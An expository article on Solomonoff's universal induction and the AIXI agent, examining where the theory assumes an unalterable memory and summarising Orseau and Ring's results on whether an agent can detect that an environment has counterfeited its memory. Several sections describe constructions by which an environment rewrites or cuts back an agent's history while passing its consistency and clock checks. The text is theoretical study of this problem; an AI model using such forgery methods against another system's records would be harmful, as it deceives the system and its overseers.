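# Universal induction for agents whose memory can be altered

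## What is universal induction?

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It predicts how a sequence of data will continue by averaging over every explanation that can be written as a computer program and fits the data so far, with more weight on shorter programs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) combines the theory with decision theory to define AIXI, an ideal agent that both predicts and acts.

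Suppose an agent wakes up remembering nothing and finds a diary in its own handwriting. The diary has one entry per day, 0 for a dry day and 1 for a wet one, and reads 0101. Universal induction can predict tomorrow's entry, and under mild assumptions it predicts very well. But most people would also want to know whether the entries are the ones they wrote at the time, and whether any pages are missing. The theory can't express these questions, because its formulas take the string 0101 as given and have no symbol for the actual weather. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain that induction concerns future observations, since the data already seen are "static". Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, observe that models in this tradition typically give the agent unlimited computing resources and, with them, a perfect memory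 of all its past interactions with the world.

Assuming that an agent's memory can't be altered is harmless for many purposes. The assumption causes difficulties when other people, or the agent itself, can alter that memory.

### Programs as explanations

A program is a finite string of bits that a Turing machine reads as instructions. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a finite table of rules, an input tape that holds the program, a work tape for intermediate results, and an output tape. Solomonoff's theory uses a monotone machine, which Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe as having a read-only input tape and a write-only output tape, each running in one direction. The machine can add bits to the end of its output but can't erase or change earlier ones. Some monotone machines are universal, meaning that they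 can simulate any other monotone machine after reading the right opening bits. The theory fixes one of these, U, as its reference machine.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x. The programs here must form a prefix-free set, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program outputs it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to or above a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list outputs them. The complexity of a hypothesis ν, written K(ν), is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

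The universal prior then assigns to a string x the number

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p. The sum runs over minimal programs only, those that would no longer print x if one cut a bit off the end. There is a simple way to picture M(x). Feed the machine coin tosses instead of a program, and M(x) is the probability that its output starts with x. Ten particular bits come up with probability 1/1024, so a ten-bit program contributes 1/1024.

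Rathmanner and Hutter show that this preference for short programs follows from treating all programs alike. They give every bit string of some large length L the same weight. Any bits after the end of a program have no effect, so a ten-bit program accounts for 2^(L−10) of these strings and a twenty-bit program for only 2^(L−20). The shorter program therefore gets about a thousand times as much weight.

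The prior has another form, as a weighted mixture of hypotheses:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) over all computable hypotheses ν.

Here ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to a sequence beginning with x, and the hypotheses may involve chance. The two forms agree up to a constant factor, roughly because a hypothesis involving chance is a mixture of definite ones. For example, someone who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely is spreading their belief over definite futures, with 60 per cent of it on futures where it rains.

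For an ordinary probability distribution, the probability of x equals the probability of x followed by 0 plus that of x followed by 1. For M, this sum can be less than the probability of x, because some programs print x and then compute forever without printing another bit. A probability assignment that allows such a shortfall is called a semimeasure. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the need for semimeasures to the fact that no computer can list exactly those computable hypotheses whose probabilities always add up. A computer can list all the monotone machines, but some of those stop printing bits. Strictly, then, the "computable hypotheses" in the mixture are all the semimeasures whose values a computer can approach from below.

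### The diary, worked through

The predicted probability that the next bit after x is 0 is M(x0)/M(x). M is a sum of infinitely many terms, so this example uses an invented machine with just four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Program length | Prior weight | Probability of 0101 | Weight after 0101 | Share after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3 bits | 64/512 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 64/512 | 1/16 | 4/512 | 19% |
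| 01 repeated forever | 5 bits | 16/512 | 1 | 16/512 | 76% |
| 0101, then 1 forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1 | 1/512 | 5% |

Before the agent opens the diary, "always 0" and "fair coin" each hold 44 per cent of the total weight, and alternation holds 11 per cent. After four entries, alternation has the most, with 16/21 of the total. The bottom row fits the diary equally well, but its program is four bits longer, so it has a sixteenth of alternation's weight. For tomorrow, alternation predicts dry, the fair coin gives dry and wet equal probability, and the bottom row predicts wet, so the probability of a dry day is (16 + 2)/21, or about 86 per cent. If tomorrow is dry, the bottom row is ruled out and alternation's share rises to 16/18.

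The coin row also shows how the two forms of the prior agree. The coin hypothesis can be read as a three-bit instruction to copy the rest of the input to the output. The program that prints 0101 is then those three bits followed by 0101, so it is seven bits long and has weight 1/128. In the mixture, the coin row contributes the same amount, a prior of 1/8 times a probability of 1/16.

The hypothesis "always 0" now has probability zero, and no later observation can raise it. If every day had been dry and somebody had altered the second and fourth entries, the calculation would be the same, and the true hypothesis about the weather would be permanently ruled out.

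### Why the predictions converge

The strength of the theory rests on one inequality, known as dominance. For every hypothesis ν in the mixture and every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

The inequality holds because the right-hand side is one term of the sum that defines ξ(x), and none of the other terms is negative. In the toy example, the mixture gives every alternating string a probability of at least 1/32, however long the string is.

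That floor limits how often the predictor can go wrong. The probability of a long string is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each successive bit. The product shrinks whenever the predictor gives the actual bit a probability below 1, but dominance keeps it from shrinking below the floor. If the weather does alternate, the predictor can give the actual weather a probability of one half or less on at most five days, however long the diary is, because a sixth such day would push the product under 1/32. Hutter derives a general bound for any computable sequence. If the difference between 1 and the probability given to the actual bit is squared at each step, the sum of these squares over all time is at most ½ ln 2 times the complexity of the sequence. Because the sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so the predictions approach certainty.

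Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 extends this to sequences that involve chance. Let μ be the true probability distribution, and let it be computable. Then

the sum over all t of E[(M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant,

where "past" means the bits before step t and E averages over the pasts that μ might produce. The argument is the same one, on average. Score each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. By dominance, the mixture's total score can exceed that of someone who knew μ from the start by at most K(μ) bits, on any sequence of any length. Every gap between the two forecasts uses up some of that allowance. For a law of nature that takes 100 bits to write down, the bound on the total squared error is about 35 plus the constant. The theorem asks for very little in return. The days need not be independent of one another,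 the pattern need not stay the same over time, and nobody has to know μ.

It leaves open when the errors will occur. For computable sequences, Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on the error of each single prediction, which after n observations depends on K(n), the complexity of the number n. The predictor gives a slightly higher probability to a white raven after exactly 1,000,000 black ones than after 982,093, because a million is the simpler number. They defend this as reasonable caution and add that real observers seldom know n anyway. Their remedy is to put a prior over the number of past observations and average, which smooths out these variations. This slightly relaxes the assumption of perfect memory, since the observer has lost count of its past observations but still trusts its record of what they were.

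Not everyone accepts the word "universal". K and M depend on the reference machine, and although changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, that constant can be arbitrarily large. No program can compute K or M exactly, either. Sterkenburg builds on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that for any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that it never learns. Each next bit in the sequence is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A predictor that learns every computable pattern therefore cannot be computable, and Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. Defenders accept the incomputability and answer that the theory is an ideal to approximate. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard", and Rathmanner and Hutter hold the prior to be "completely objective". Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation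 if one picks the machine to suit it, which does seem to leave the ideal with little practical use as a guide. Whoever is right, the problem with the diary remains, because an observer who could compute M would still have only the diary to put into it.

### From predicting to acting

An agent observes its environment, as a predictor does, but also acts on it. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns an observation oₜ. The history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for each history. Hutter models the agent and environment as two machines joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape and the environment writes its observations on the other. Each machine also has a work tape that the other machine cannot access.

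The universal prior carries over with little change. An environment is now a program q that turns actions into observations, with a prior weight that for AIXI is 2^(−ℓ(q)). The probability ρ of a run of observations, given the actions, is the total weight of the environments that would have answered those actions with those observations. Write h for the history so far, and hao for the same history with one more action a and observation o at the end. The value of taking action a after history h is then

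V(h, a) = the sum over o of ρ(o | h, a) · [ γₜ · u(hao) + the maximum over a′ of V(hao, a′) ].

Here u is the utility of the lengthened history and γₜ is a time discount, a weight on step t chosen so that the weights have a finite sum. The agent takes the action with the highest value. The formula averages over observations, because the agent cannot be sure which one will follow its action, and maximises over the next action, because the agent will have seen the observation by then and can use it to choose. The same two operations repeat inside V(hao, a′), and so on. Orseau and Ring use this version. Hutter's original formula for AIXI uses the reward as the utility, weights every step equally, and stops at a fixed last step, after which the value is zero.

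Suppose an agent playing chess receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 at every other moment. If it cared only about its next reward, it would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another. The recursion has to look far ahead so that the value of an opening move takes into account the reward for a later win.

The guarantees for an acting agent are weaker than those for a predictor. The agent's forecasts still converge to the truth along the history it actually experiences, but Hutter notes that no acting agent can have a bound like the one for a predictor's losses. Actions, unlike predictions, change the environment, and a wrong one can shut the agent out of all later reward before it can learn better. AIXI is still Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

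Nothing in the recursion forces the utility to be a reward, and the work on alterable memory compares agents that differ in what they want. The reward-seeking agent has

u = rₜ,

a number between 0 and 1 that it reads off its latest observation. AIXI is an agent of this type. The prediction-seeking agent has

u = 1 if oₜ is the observation that ρ made most probable, and u = 0 otherwise,

so it gains by guessing its next observation correctly. The knowledge-seeking agent has

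u = −ρ(o₁…oₜ | a₁…aₜ).

Since ρ is the total weight of the environments that still fit the history, this utility rises as the history rules out wrong hypotheses. In the diary example, where there are no actions, ρ fell from 145/512 to 21/512 over four entries, so the utility rose from about −0.28 to −0.04. An observation that every remaining hypothesis predicted with certainty would have left the utility unchanged.

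*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* also gives these agents different horizons. The reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents count every step up to a fixed distance ahead. The knowledge-seeking agent counts only how much it will know at the end of that period, so it can accept learning little in the earlier steps if that lets it know more by the end. The paper describes it as in many ways the opposite of the prediction-seeking agent, which would do best with completely predictable observations, such as a sequence of all 0s.

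## Where do the standard definitions assume that the record cannot change?

The assumption that memory is reliable enters universal induction through four definitions and results: the machine's output tape, the rule for conditional probability, the convergence theorem and AIXI's recursion. All four have other purposes, and no axiom states the assumption.

### The output tape

A monotone machine can't erase its output, so a program that prints 0 first never counts towards M(1) in the universal prior M. If the machine could erase, the same program could count towards both M(0) and M(1), and the two could add up to more than 1.

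If the machine could erase its output, a short program might write 0, delete it, write 1, delete that, and repeat this forever. Its output would begin with 0 at some moments and with 1 at others, so its weight would count towards both M(0) and M(1), and their sum could exceed 1.

The tape holds both what a hypothetical world produces and what the predictor remembers of that world. A one-way tape works for the world's output, because later events don't change what happened earlier. It works for the predictor's memory only if nobody interferes with that memory. A program can simulate somebody burning a diary, because it can rewrite its work tape, but it can't erase anything from the one-way tape that represents the predictor's own past.

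The mixture form of the prior also assumes that the record cannot change. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the semimeasures in the mixture correspond to monotone machines. Every hypothesis in the mixture is therefore about a string that only grows.

### The ratio M(xy)/M(x)

After the string x, the probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x). In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) treats the string as an observer's complete state, which includes everything in its memory and what it observes now. He wants a probability for moving from any state to any other, including states that hold less information, but the ratio covers only states that begin with x. Algorithmic probability, his name for a normalised universal prior, therefore describes an observer who "never forgets anything", and he uses it as an approximation for cases where forgetting doesn't matter.

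Suppose an agent's memory holds 10110 and, one step later, 100. Applying the ratio requires a string y such that 10110 followed by y is 100. No such string exists, because adding bits to a five-bit string can't produce a three-bit one. The theory therefore defines no conditional probability for this step.

On the four-hypothesis machine from the diary example, dividing M(100) by M(10110) gives 4, which can't be a probability. Only the fair coin can produce either string, and it gives 100 a probability of 1/8 and 10110 a probability of 1/32. Using the weight of the programs whose output begins with both strings doesn't work either. That weight is 0 because the third bits differ, so a change that happened would count as impossible.

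The shortfall in a semimeasure is the probability of programs that stop printing, so it does not cover cases where the memory is altered, and it does not specify what the memory would hold instead. Müller's normalisation removes the shortfall and divides all the probability between 101100 and 101101.

Once the memory holds 100, the calculation works again. M(1000)/M(100) is defined, and the agent predicts a fourth bit as if it had lived for three steps. Only someone who compares the two memory states can see the gap. This is the starting point for Orseau and Ring's replacement for the prior, which assigns probabilities to memory states themselves.

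### The true sequence

Solomonoff's convergence theorem compares the forecasts that M and μ make from the same past, which μ generated. If the predictor's memory doesn't match that past, the difference that matters is between M(0 | memory) and μ(0 | true past), which the theorem doesn't cover.

The proof also assumes that the past stays the same, because it uses dominance to put a lower bound on the product of the successive forecasts. In Hutter's derivation, that product equals M(x₁x₂x₃…) because each forecast is a ratio whose denominator cancels the numerator of the one before. If somebody changes the record between two forecasts, the terms no longer cancel and the lower bound no longer follows.

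Suppose the weather alternates, starting dry, and every night somebody tears out the diary's only page. Each morning the predictor starts again from its prior, which on the four-hypothesis machine gives a dry day a probability of 113/145, or 78 per cent. The squared error is about 0.05 on every dry day and 0.61 on every wet one. For a five-bit pattern, the bound on the total squared error over all time is 1.73, but the total here exceeds that on the sixth day and keeps growing.

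A single alteration does much less harm. If somebody rewrites the diary once, it is still a computable sequence with a false beginning and a true continuation. The simple law of the weather stays ruled out, but a longer program can replace it by printing the false entries and then following the law. The bound applies with the complexity of the altered sequence, so the forecasts still converge as long as the record stays fixed from then on.

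### AIXI's recursion

AIXI's policy uses the whole history at every step, and Hutter's tapes protect that history from change. The agent's input tape moves in only one direction, so the agent can't reread an observation and must use its private work tape to store whatever it will need later.

A deterministic agent doesn't need to store its actions, because it can work out the first from its own program, the second from the program and the first input, and so on. Hutter uses this fact to remove past actions from the formula. If the recorded inputs are correct, the reconstructed actions are too, but a single false input can make the agent reconstruct its later actions incorrectly.

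In the recursion, the lengthened history hao represents both the agent's next situation and what the agent will know about it. The formula takes the maximum over the next action, which assumes that the later agent will choose based on hao. If action a leads to an erasure and the later agent finds only 100, it will choose what is best after 100, which may be a bad choice in its real situation. The formula still values a as if the later agent would make the best choice given hao.

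Hutter notes that every state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime, because the states are complete histories. The agent can therefore tell which step it is on by counting the entries in its history. The recursion that defines value must also end, because each step lengthens the history until the last step. If memory could shrink, the value of the history 100 might depend on the value of 10110, which might in turn depend on the value of 100.

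### Is tampering just another environment?

Critics of AIXI call this arrangement Cartesian, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. AIXI has hypotheses about the inputs it will receive, but none in which its own computation is a process in the world. The usual illustration is an agent that drops an anvil on its own head. It can predict various inputs after the impact, but not that the inputs will end. Adding programs that halt hardly helps, because a halt instruction makes a program longer, which lowers its prior probability, and nothing in the agent's experience so far offsets that. AIXI also can't represent itself exactly, since it is incomputable and all its hypotheses are programs. Such an agent could learn a lot about the computer it runs on without connecting damage to that computer with damage to its own memory.

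Defenders reply that AIXI can model death like any other environment, as one that gives the observation "nothing" and a fixed reward forever. AIXI's hypotheses include such environments. An agent that has never met an anvil may well misjudge one, but so may any learner, and a teacher can use low rewards to keep it away from danger. Defenders also treat modifying the agent as a change in its environment. Suppose somebody rewires a robot so that after step 718, choosing action a₁ has the effect of a₂. AIXI records that it chose a₁ and sees the right arm move instead of the left. It can learn this change if the change is computable. If it isn't, no computable agent could fully learn it either.

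The same reasoning seems to extend to memory. A program could simulate the world, including the agent's hardware and the person tampering with it, and then write the altered contents to the agent's input tape in one pass. The monotone machine never has to erase anything, because the simulated tampering ends before printing starts. The program consists of the laws of the simulated world plus a bridging rule, which finds the agent's memory in that world and translates it into symbols. Tampering lengthens the program by a constant plus the complexity of the alteration. If this is right, the universal prior already contains every computable way of altering a memory, and the theory doesn't need to change.

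The argument succeeds for altered inputs. If a rain gauge inverts every reading from day 718 onwards, the matching program must contain the law of the weather, an instruction to invert, and the number 718. The agent received the inverted readings, so its record of them is accurate. All four definitions and results above therefore apply unchanged.

Suppose an agent's memory changes from 10110 to 100, and let p be a program that simulates this change and prints 100. After the change, p fits the memory and can forecast the next observation, so the agent then has an explanation of what happened. Before the change, p has a weight of zero because its third bit is wrong, and every surviving program prints 10110 and then adds to it. The agent can predict that it will see a hand reaching for its memory chip, but it has no hypothesis under which its memory will next hold 100. If the memory later changes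 to 0111, p also fails and another program has to replace it.

Each memory state has an explanation, but moving from one state to the next has no probability, and an agent needs that probability to judge an action that would erase its memory. Its past also doesn't determine what its tape will show after the erasure. On some hypotheses, the observations of its successor, the agent after the erasure, continue the old history, and AIXI plans as if it will forget nothing. On others, the tape goes blank, and the rewards its successor collects are not counted. One proposed repair credits those rewards to the original agent, using reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracles.

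**Stored actions that differ from those taken.** In the rewired robot example, the record of the agent's actions was correct. Suppose instead that an agent has two levers, where the left always gives 1 and the right always gives 0. It pulls the left lever twice, sees 1 each time, and then somebody changes the first stored action to "right". The record now shows the right lever giving 1, so the true environment gets weight zero. A longer program, in which the right lever gives 1 on the first pull and 0 ever after, keeps positive weight, so the agent may still predict quite well.

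The agent can't use a false record of its own action as evidence. In Hutter's notation, actions are always conditions, and no environment assigns them a probability, because the agent is assumed to have chosen them. If the agent's policy would never have started with the right lever, finding "right" recorded as its first action points to tampering, but no environment gains or loses weight for having put the word there.

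In the standard definitions, the agent's formula contains the last step and the time discount, and it takes the current time from the length of the history. If somebody shortens the history, the agent miscounts the steps it has left. Suppose an agent lives for six steps, and after five somebody cuts its memory from 10110 to 100. It has one action left, but it counts three entries and plans for three more steps. Offered a reward of ½ now or 1 two steps later, it may well wait and get nothing. An environment program can keep a correct clock on its own work tape, but that doesn't correct the time in the agent's formula.

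Losing count also makes it unclear how much weight a moment should have. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. After heads, they wake her on Monday only. After tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Her memory is the same at all three possible awakenings. If a program uses one bit for the coin and, after tails, one more for the day, the awakenings have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But the bridging rule may instead find the Monday awakening by default and need five extra bits to find the Tuesday one. Heads and tails on Monday then have probabilities of about 49 per cent each, and Tuesday has under 2 per cent. Calling the tampering "another program" leaves this choice to the details of the bridging rule, which seems too much to leave open because the two rules would support very different bets.

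### Machines that can edit their output

Another possible repair is to let the machine erase. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* defines machines that do this, and he also published their theory in a 2002 journal article on hierarchies of generalised Kolmogorov complexities. His General Turing Machine can move back along its output tape, overwrite any bit and delete the last one. His Enumerable Output Machine can also edit its output, but only if the result comes later in alphabetical order. For example, a General Turing Machine could change 10110 to 100, but an Enumerable Output Machine couldn't, because 100 comes earlier in that order.

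Most of these programs never halt, so Schmidhuber says that a program computes x if every initial part of its output eventually stops changing and agrees with x. For example, no monotone machine can print the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program on a list of all programs halts and 0 otherwise, since that would solve the halting problem. A machine that can edit its output can compute this sequence by writing 0 for every program, running them all side by side, and changing a program's 0 to 1 if it halts. Each bit changes at most once, but there is no general way to calculate in advance when a given stretch of the sequence will be final. Chernov and Schmidhuber note that the functions on whole numbers that are computable in this limiting sense are exactly those computable with an oracle for the halting problem.

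Letting a machine edit its output can make descriptions much shorter. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. A monotone machine needs a program of about n bits to print the first n bits of Ω, while an Enumerable Output Machine needs only on the order of log n bits.

These machines have universal priors of their own. When a universal Enumerable Output Machine is fed coin tosses, the probability that its output settles on something beginning with x is, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's universal cumulatively enumerable measure. A measure is cumulatively enumerable if a computer can approach from below the combined probability of all strings from x onwards in alphabetical order. The universal measure dominates Solomonoff's prior and gives some strings far more probability than that prior does.

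With unrestricted editing the results are weaker. Some programs on a General Turing Machine keep changing their output forever, so the probabilities of the settled outputs add up to less than 1. No program can decide in general which programs will settle, even if it may revise its answer finitely many times. Schmidhuber also includes a proof by Hutter that no approximable prior dominates all the others, where a prior is approximable if a computer can produce estimates that converge to each of its values. For any candidate prior, Hutter divides the strings into longer and longer blocks and finds the string in each block to which the candidate gives the least probability. He then builds a rival prior that gives the chosen string in the nth block about n times as much probability as the candidate does. Because this ratio grows with n, no constant factor can make up for it, and the candidate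 does not dominate the rival.

None of these priors describes an altered memory, because they give probability only to the output that finally settles. If a program writes 10110, changes it to 100 and leaves it there, all its weight goes to strings that begin with 100. The earlier state gets no weight, although an agent might have looked at its memory at that moment and had to act on it. The edits also happen outside the time that an agent would experience. Schmidhuber's output tape holds the history of a universe, and the machine revises that history while computing it. The inhabitants of the universe live through only the finished version and never notice a revision. When Schmidhuber predicts the future from a history x, he compares the probabilities of strings xy that extend it, as Solomonoff does.

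The worst case is a memory that somebody keeps altering. If the output tape holds the contents of the diary, and a page appears every day and disappears every night, the output never settles, so the program that produces it contributes nothing to the probability of any string.

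## Can an agent with unlimited computing power tell that its memory has been altered?

An agent with unlimited computing power can sometimes tell that its memory has been altered. If it can work out what it would have done at every earlier moment, it can compare this with the actions in its memory, and a mismatch proves that the record is false. Orseau and Ring prove this, and also prove that an environment can alter the memory repeatedly without ever causing a mismatch. They argue, without fully proving it, that whether a reliable clock would help depends on what the agent wants.

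### An environment that writes the memory

At step t the agent has a memory state mₜ and chooses an action. The environment's output oₜ then becomes the agent's entire next memory state, so mₜ₊₁ = oₜ. The first memory state is empty. Each later one holds a visible history, a list of action-observation pairs such as "left, 1". An ordinary environment would repeat the old list and add one pair, but this one can output any list of any length. The agent doesn't know this, and it puts the visible history into the usual value formula and acts as if everything in it had happened.

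In this part of the theory, both the agent and the environment are deterministic. When two actions have the same value, the agent takes the one that comes first in a fixed order, so the policy π gives exactly one action for each visible history.

Orseau and Ring's first five definitions introduce these terms:

| Term | Meaning | Can the agent check it? |
|---|---|---|
| True history | The memory always holds one pair per past step, and each memory state begins with the whole of the one before | No, because it has only its current memory |
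| Counterfeit history | Any history that isn't true | Sometimes |
| Policy-consistent history | Every action in it is the one that π gives after the pairs before it | Yes |
| Modification | A change of memory after which the new state doesn't begin with the whole of the old one | No, because it would need both states |
| Watch-consistent history | The number of pairs equals the number of steps that have really passed | Only with a clock that it can trust |

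A history can be partly fake even if none of its earlier entries were changed. If the environment adds ten invented pairs to the end of the list at once, the list is too long, but it still begins with the old list.

The definition of a true history also seems to need a condition that each new pair records the action the agent actually took. Suppose the agent pulls the left lever, but the environment writes "right" and that entry never changes. The history still meets the definition, because the list has the correct length and each memory state begins with the previous one, but Orseau and Ring clearly want to call it counterfeit. No such condition is possible for observations, because in this model an observation is whatever the environment first writes.

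### Testing the recorded actions

By Theorem 1, some visible histories are provably counterfeit. The agent can prove this by working out what its policy π would have done at each point in its memory and comparing that with the recorded action. If any action differs, the history can't be true. For an agent like AIXI, whose policy no program can compute, running this test takes unlimited computing power.

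A much simpler agent shows what the test can catch. This one pulls the left lever first, repeats its last action after a 1, and switches levers after a 0. Its memory reads

left, 1; left, 0; right, 1.

All three actions fit the policy. If somebody changes the first observation to 0, the agent should have switched to the right lever at the second step, but the recorded action is "left", so the agent detects the change. If somebody changes the second observation to 1, the agent should have stayed with the left lever at the third step, but the recorded action is "right", so it detects this change too. If somebody changes the third observation to 0, the test can't detect the change because no recorded action comes after it, and the agent will now pull the left lever instead of the right one.

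With two actions and two observations, three pairs can be filled in 64 ways, and 8 of these pass the test, one for each sequence of observations. A random overwrite of n pairs passes with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a million for 20 pairs. The test is therefore very good at detecting accidental changes for an agent whose actions depend closely on what it sees. It is much worse for an agent that always pulls the left lever, since that agent could never detect a changed observation. The test also fails against a forger who can compute π, because the forger can choose any observations and then fill in the actions that π would take.

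Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, turn the same test into a rule for acting. Their "reality check" modifies any deterministic agent so that it repeats its first action forever after an impossible history, meaning one that contains an action the original agent wouldn't have taken. After any other history the agent acts as before, so the change makes no difference to its behaviour in an environment that keeps an accurate record.

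Alexander and colleagues studied the reality check in environments that simulate a copy of the agent and base rewards on what the copy does. They did not intend it to detect tampering. In one environment, the agent gains a point if it acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been zero, and loses a point otherwise. This makes it hard for an agent to learn from its rewards. With the reality check, the copy eventually meets a history that it treats as impossible and freezes, and from then on the environment rewards one fixed action. The researchers combined this environment with a standard pole-balancing task, ran two common learning algorithms on it for 10,000 episodes, and repeated the experiment ten times. The reality check clearly improved both algorithms' performance.

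Nobody changed the memory of the agent collecting the rewards in these experiments, so they are not evidence that freezing is a good response to tampering. Freezing looks like a bad response in Orseau and Ring's model, because an environment could write a single impossible action into the agent's memory and leave it there, and the agent would repeat its first action for the rest of its life.

### Cutting back the history

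By Theorem 2, the number of modifications can grow in proportion to the agent's lifetime while the visible history keeps growing and stays policy-consistent. The proof uses an environment that adds N pairs to the memory in the ordinary way, removes the last half of them, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats the process.

The table below shows eight steps of the lever-pulling agent with N = 4. L1 stands for "left, 1". To save a step, the environment cuts the memory back immediately instead of writing down the fourth new pair.

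| Step | Action taken | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | L1 |
| 2 | left | L1 L0 |
| 3 | right | L1 L0 R1 |
| 4 | right | L1 L1 |
| 5 | left | L1 L1 L1 |
| 6 | left | L1 L1 L1 L0 |
| 7 | right | L1 L1 L1 L0 R1 |
| 8 | right | L1 L1 L1 L1 |

Every four steps, the memory gains two pairs and the environment modifies it once. After 100 steps, the environment has made 25 modifications and the agent finds 50 pairs in its memory, all of them L1. The agent has pulled the right lever 50 times, but as far as it can tell, it has only pulled the left lever and has received a reward every time.

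The test detects no alteration because the agent took each remaining action after exactly the observations that now precede it in the record. The changed observation comes after the last remaining action, so no action in the record depends on it. The theorem therefore holds even for agents whose policies no program can compute, because the environment can copy the agent's past actions instead of computing what the agent would do.

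Orseau and Ring point out that an environment can also get more information out of the agent this way than the agent can detect. In the example, the environment has received the agent's reactions to both L1 L0 and L1 L1, but the agent remembers giving only one of them. Alexander and colleagues explain why this is normally impossible. If an ordinary environment is rewound and the agent is sent down a second path, the agent still remembers the first and may act differently because of it. An environment that can cut back the agent's memory can prevent this, and so can test the real agent on any number of paths.

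### Adding a clock

The agent in the example has only 50 pairs in its memory after 100 steps, so it could use a clock to detect the alteration. Orseau and Ring therefore suppose that the agent has a trustworthy watch and can reject any history inconsistent with it. The environment must be unable to write to the watch, so the agent now has a small piece of secure memory. Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), summarizes the general result as agents being unable to be certain in all cases. He thinks some secure memory is the more realistic assumption anyway, and would use it to authenticate the rest of the memory.

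A watch makes forgery harder because the memory must hold t pairs after the agent's t-th action. If the environment has modified the memory, the first t − 1 pairs differ from the memory the agent had when it chose that action. For the change to go unnoticed, the t-th recorded action must be what the agent would have done with those t − 1 pairs as its memory. The environment can't have observed this, because the agent had only one memory of that length. Every unnoticed modification therefore requires the environment to correctly predict at least one action the agent would have taken with a memory it never had. The environment's program can store finitely many such predictions in a list, but it needs a rule to make infinitely many.

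For an agent with a computable policy, the rule is the policy itself. An environment that contains a copy of the lever-pulling program can write any 100 observations at step 100, fill in the matching actions, and pass both tests, so the watch gives no protection. The agents in Orseau and Ring's analysis are incomputable, while their environments are all computer programs, so no environment can contain a full copy of such an agent. Whether the watch protects such an agent depends on whether its actions become predictable anyway.

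The paper presents its three claims on this question as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, because proofs would need more formalism than it sets up.

The prediction-seeking agent gains only by predicting its next observation. According to Statement 1, some environment can modify this agent's memory infinitely often while every visible history passes both tests. The argument starts from two simple environments that leave memory alone, one that always shows 0 and one that always shows 1. In each, the agent makes finitely many mistakes, then predicts perfectly while doing the same thing at every step. Orseau and Ring conclude that from some step T onwards its behaviour in both environments is computable.

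The constructed environment acts like the world of 0s for the first T steps. It then replaces the agent's memory with the one the agent would have had by then in the world of 1s. At the next step it switches back to the memory from the world of 0s, and it keeps alternating. Its program needs a list of the agent's first T actions in each world and a rule for the later ones. If the rule is "always left", the agent remembers only 0s at one step and only 1s at the next. Each history is possible on its own, so the memory passes both tests.

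The weak step in the argument is the one from good prediction to computable behaviour. The argument shows that the agent will predict perfectly if it always does the same thing, but not that it will. The agent chooses the action with the highest value, and the values are incomputable. The values of two actions might keep differing by smaller and smaller amounts, with no program able to work out which is higher.

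Statement 2 makes the same claim about reward-seeking agents such as AIXI. It relies on Orseau's earlier result that in some environments such an agent eventually stops exploring. The agent then settles on computable behaviour, and the same alternation between two memories works. Adding an exploration strategy could keep the agent trying other actions, so that it learns every environment in the long run. But an agent that collects as much reward as possible must explore in a smaller and smaller fraction of its steps, and in some environments its behaviour at the remaining steps will still be computable. If the environment can identify those steps, it can modify the agent's memory at them. Encrypting the record wouldn't help in general either, because in many environments the agent can't write to its own memory.

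For some choices of prior, Statement 2 follows from a theorem in Leike and Hutter (2015), *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, although that paper isn't about memory. For any computable policy and any ε above zero, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which AIXI sticks to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above ε. The prior gives a large share of its weight to the hypothesis that any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. Because the agent never departs, it never finds out whether this is true.

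To apply this here, let the policy be "always pull the left lever", and take two worlds that pay a reward of 1 at every step, where one always shows 0 and the other always shows 1. While the agent is in either world, that world's share of the total weight can't fall below its prior weight, because its predictions have all been correct. The expected reward of pulling left therefore can't fall below that prior weight either. If ε is smaller than both worlds' prior weights, the agent pulls left forever in both. An environment can then swap one world's history for the other's at every step, and both tests will pass. Such a prior is contrived, and for more ordinary priors Statement 2 still depends on the original argument.

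### Is the knowledge-seeking agent harder to fool?

Orseau and Ring think that an agent with unlimited computing power can tell that its memory has been altered. They claim in Statement 3 that no environment can modify a knowledge-seeking agent's memory infinitely often while every visible history stays policy-consistent and watch-consistent.

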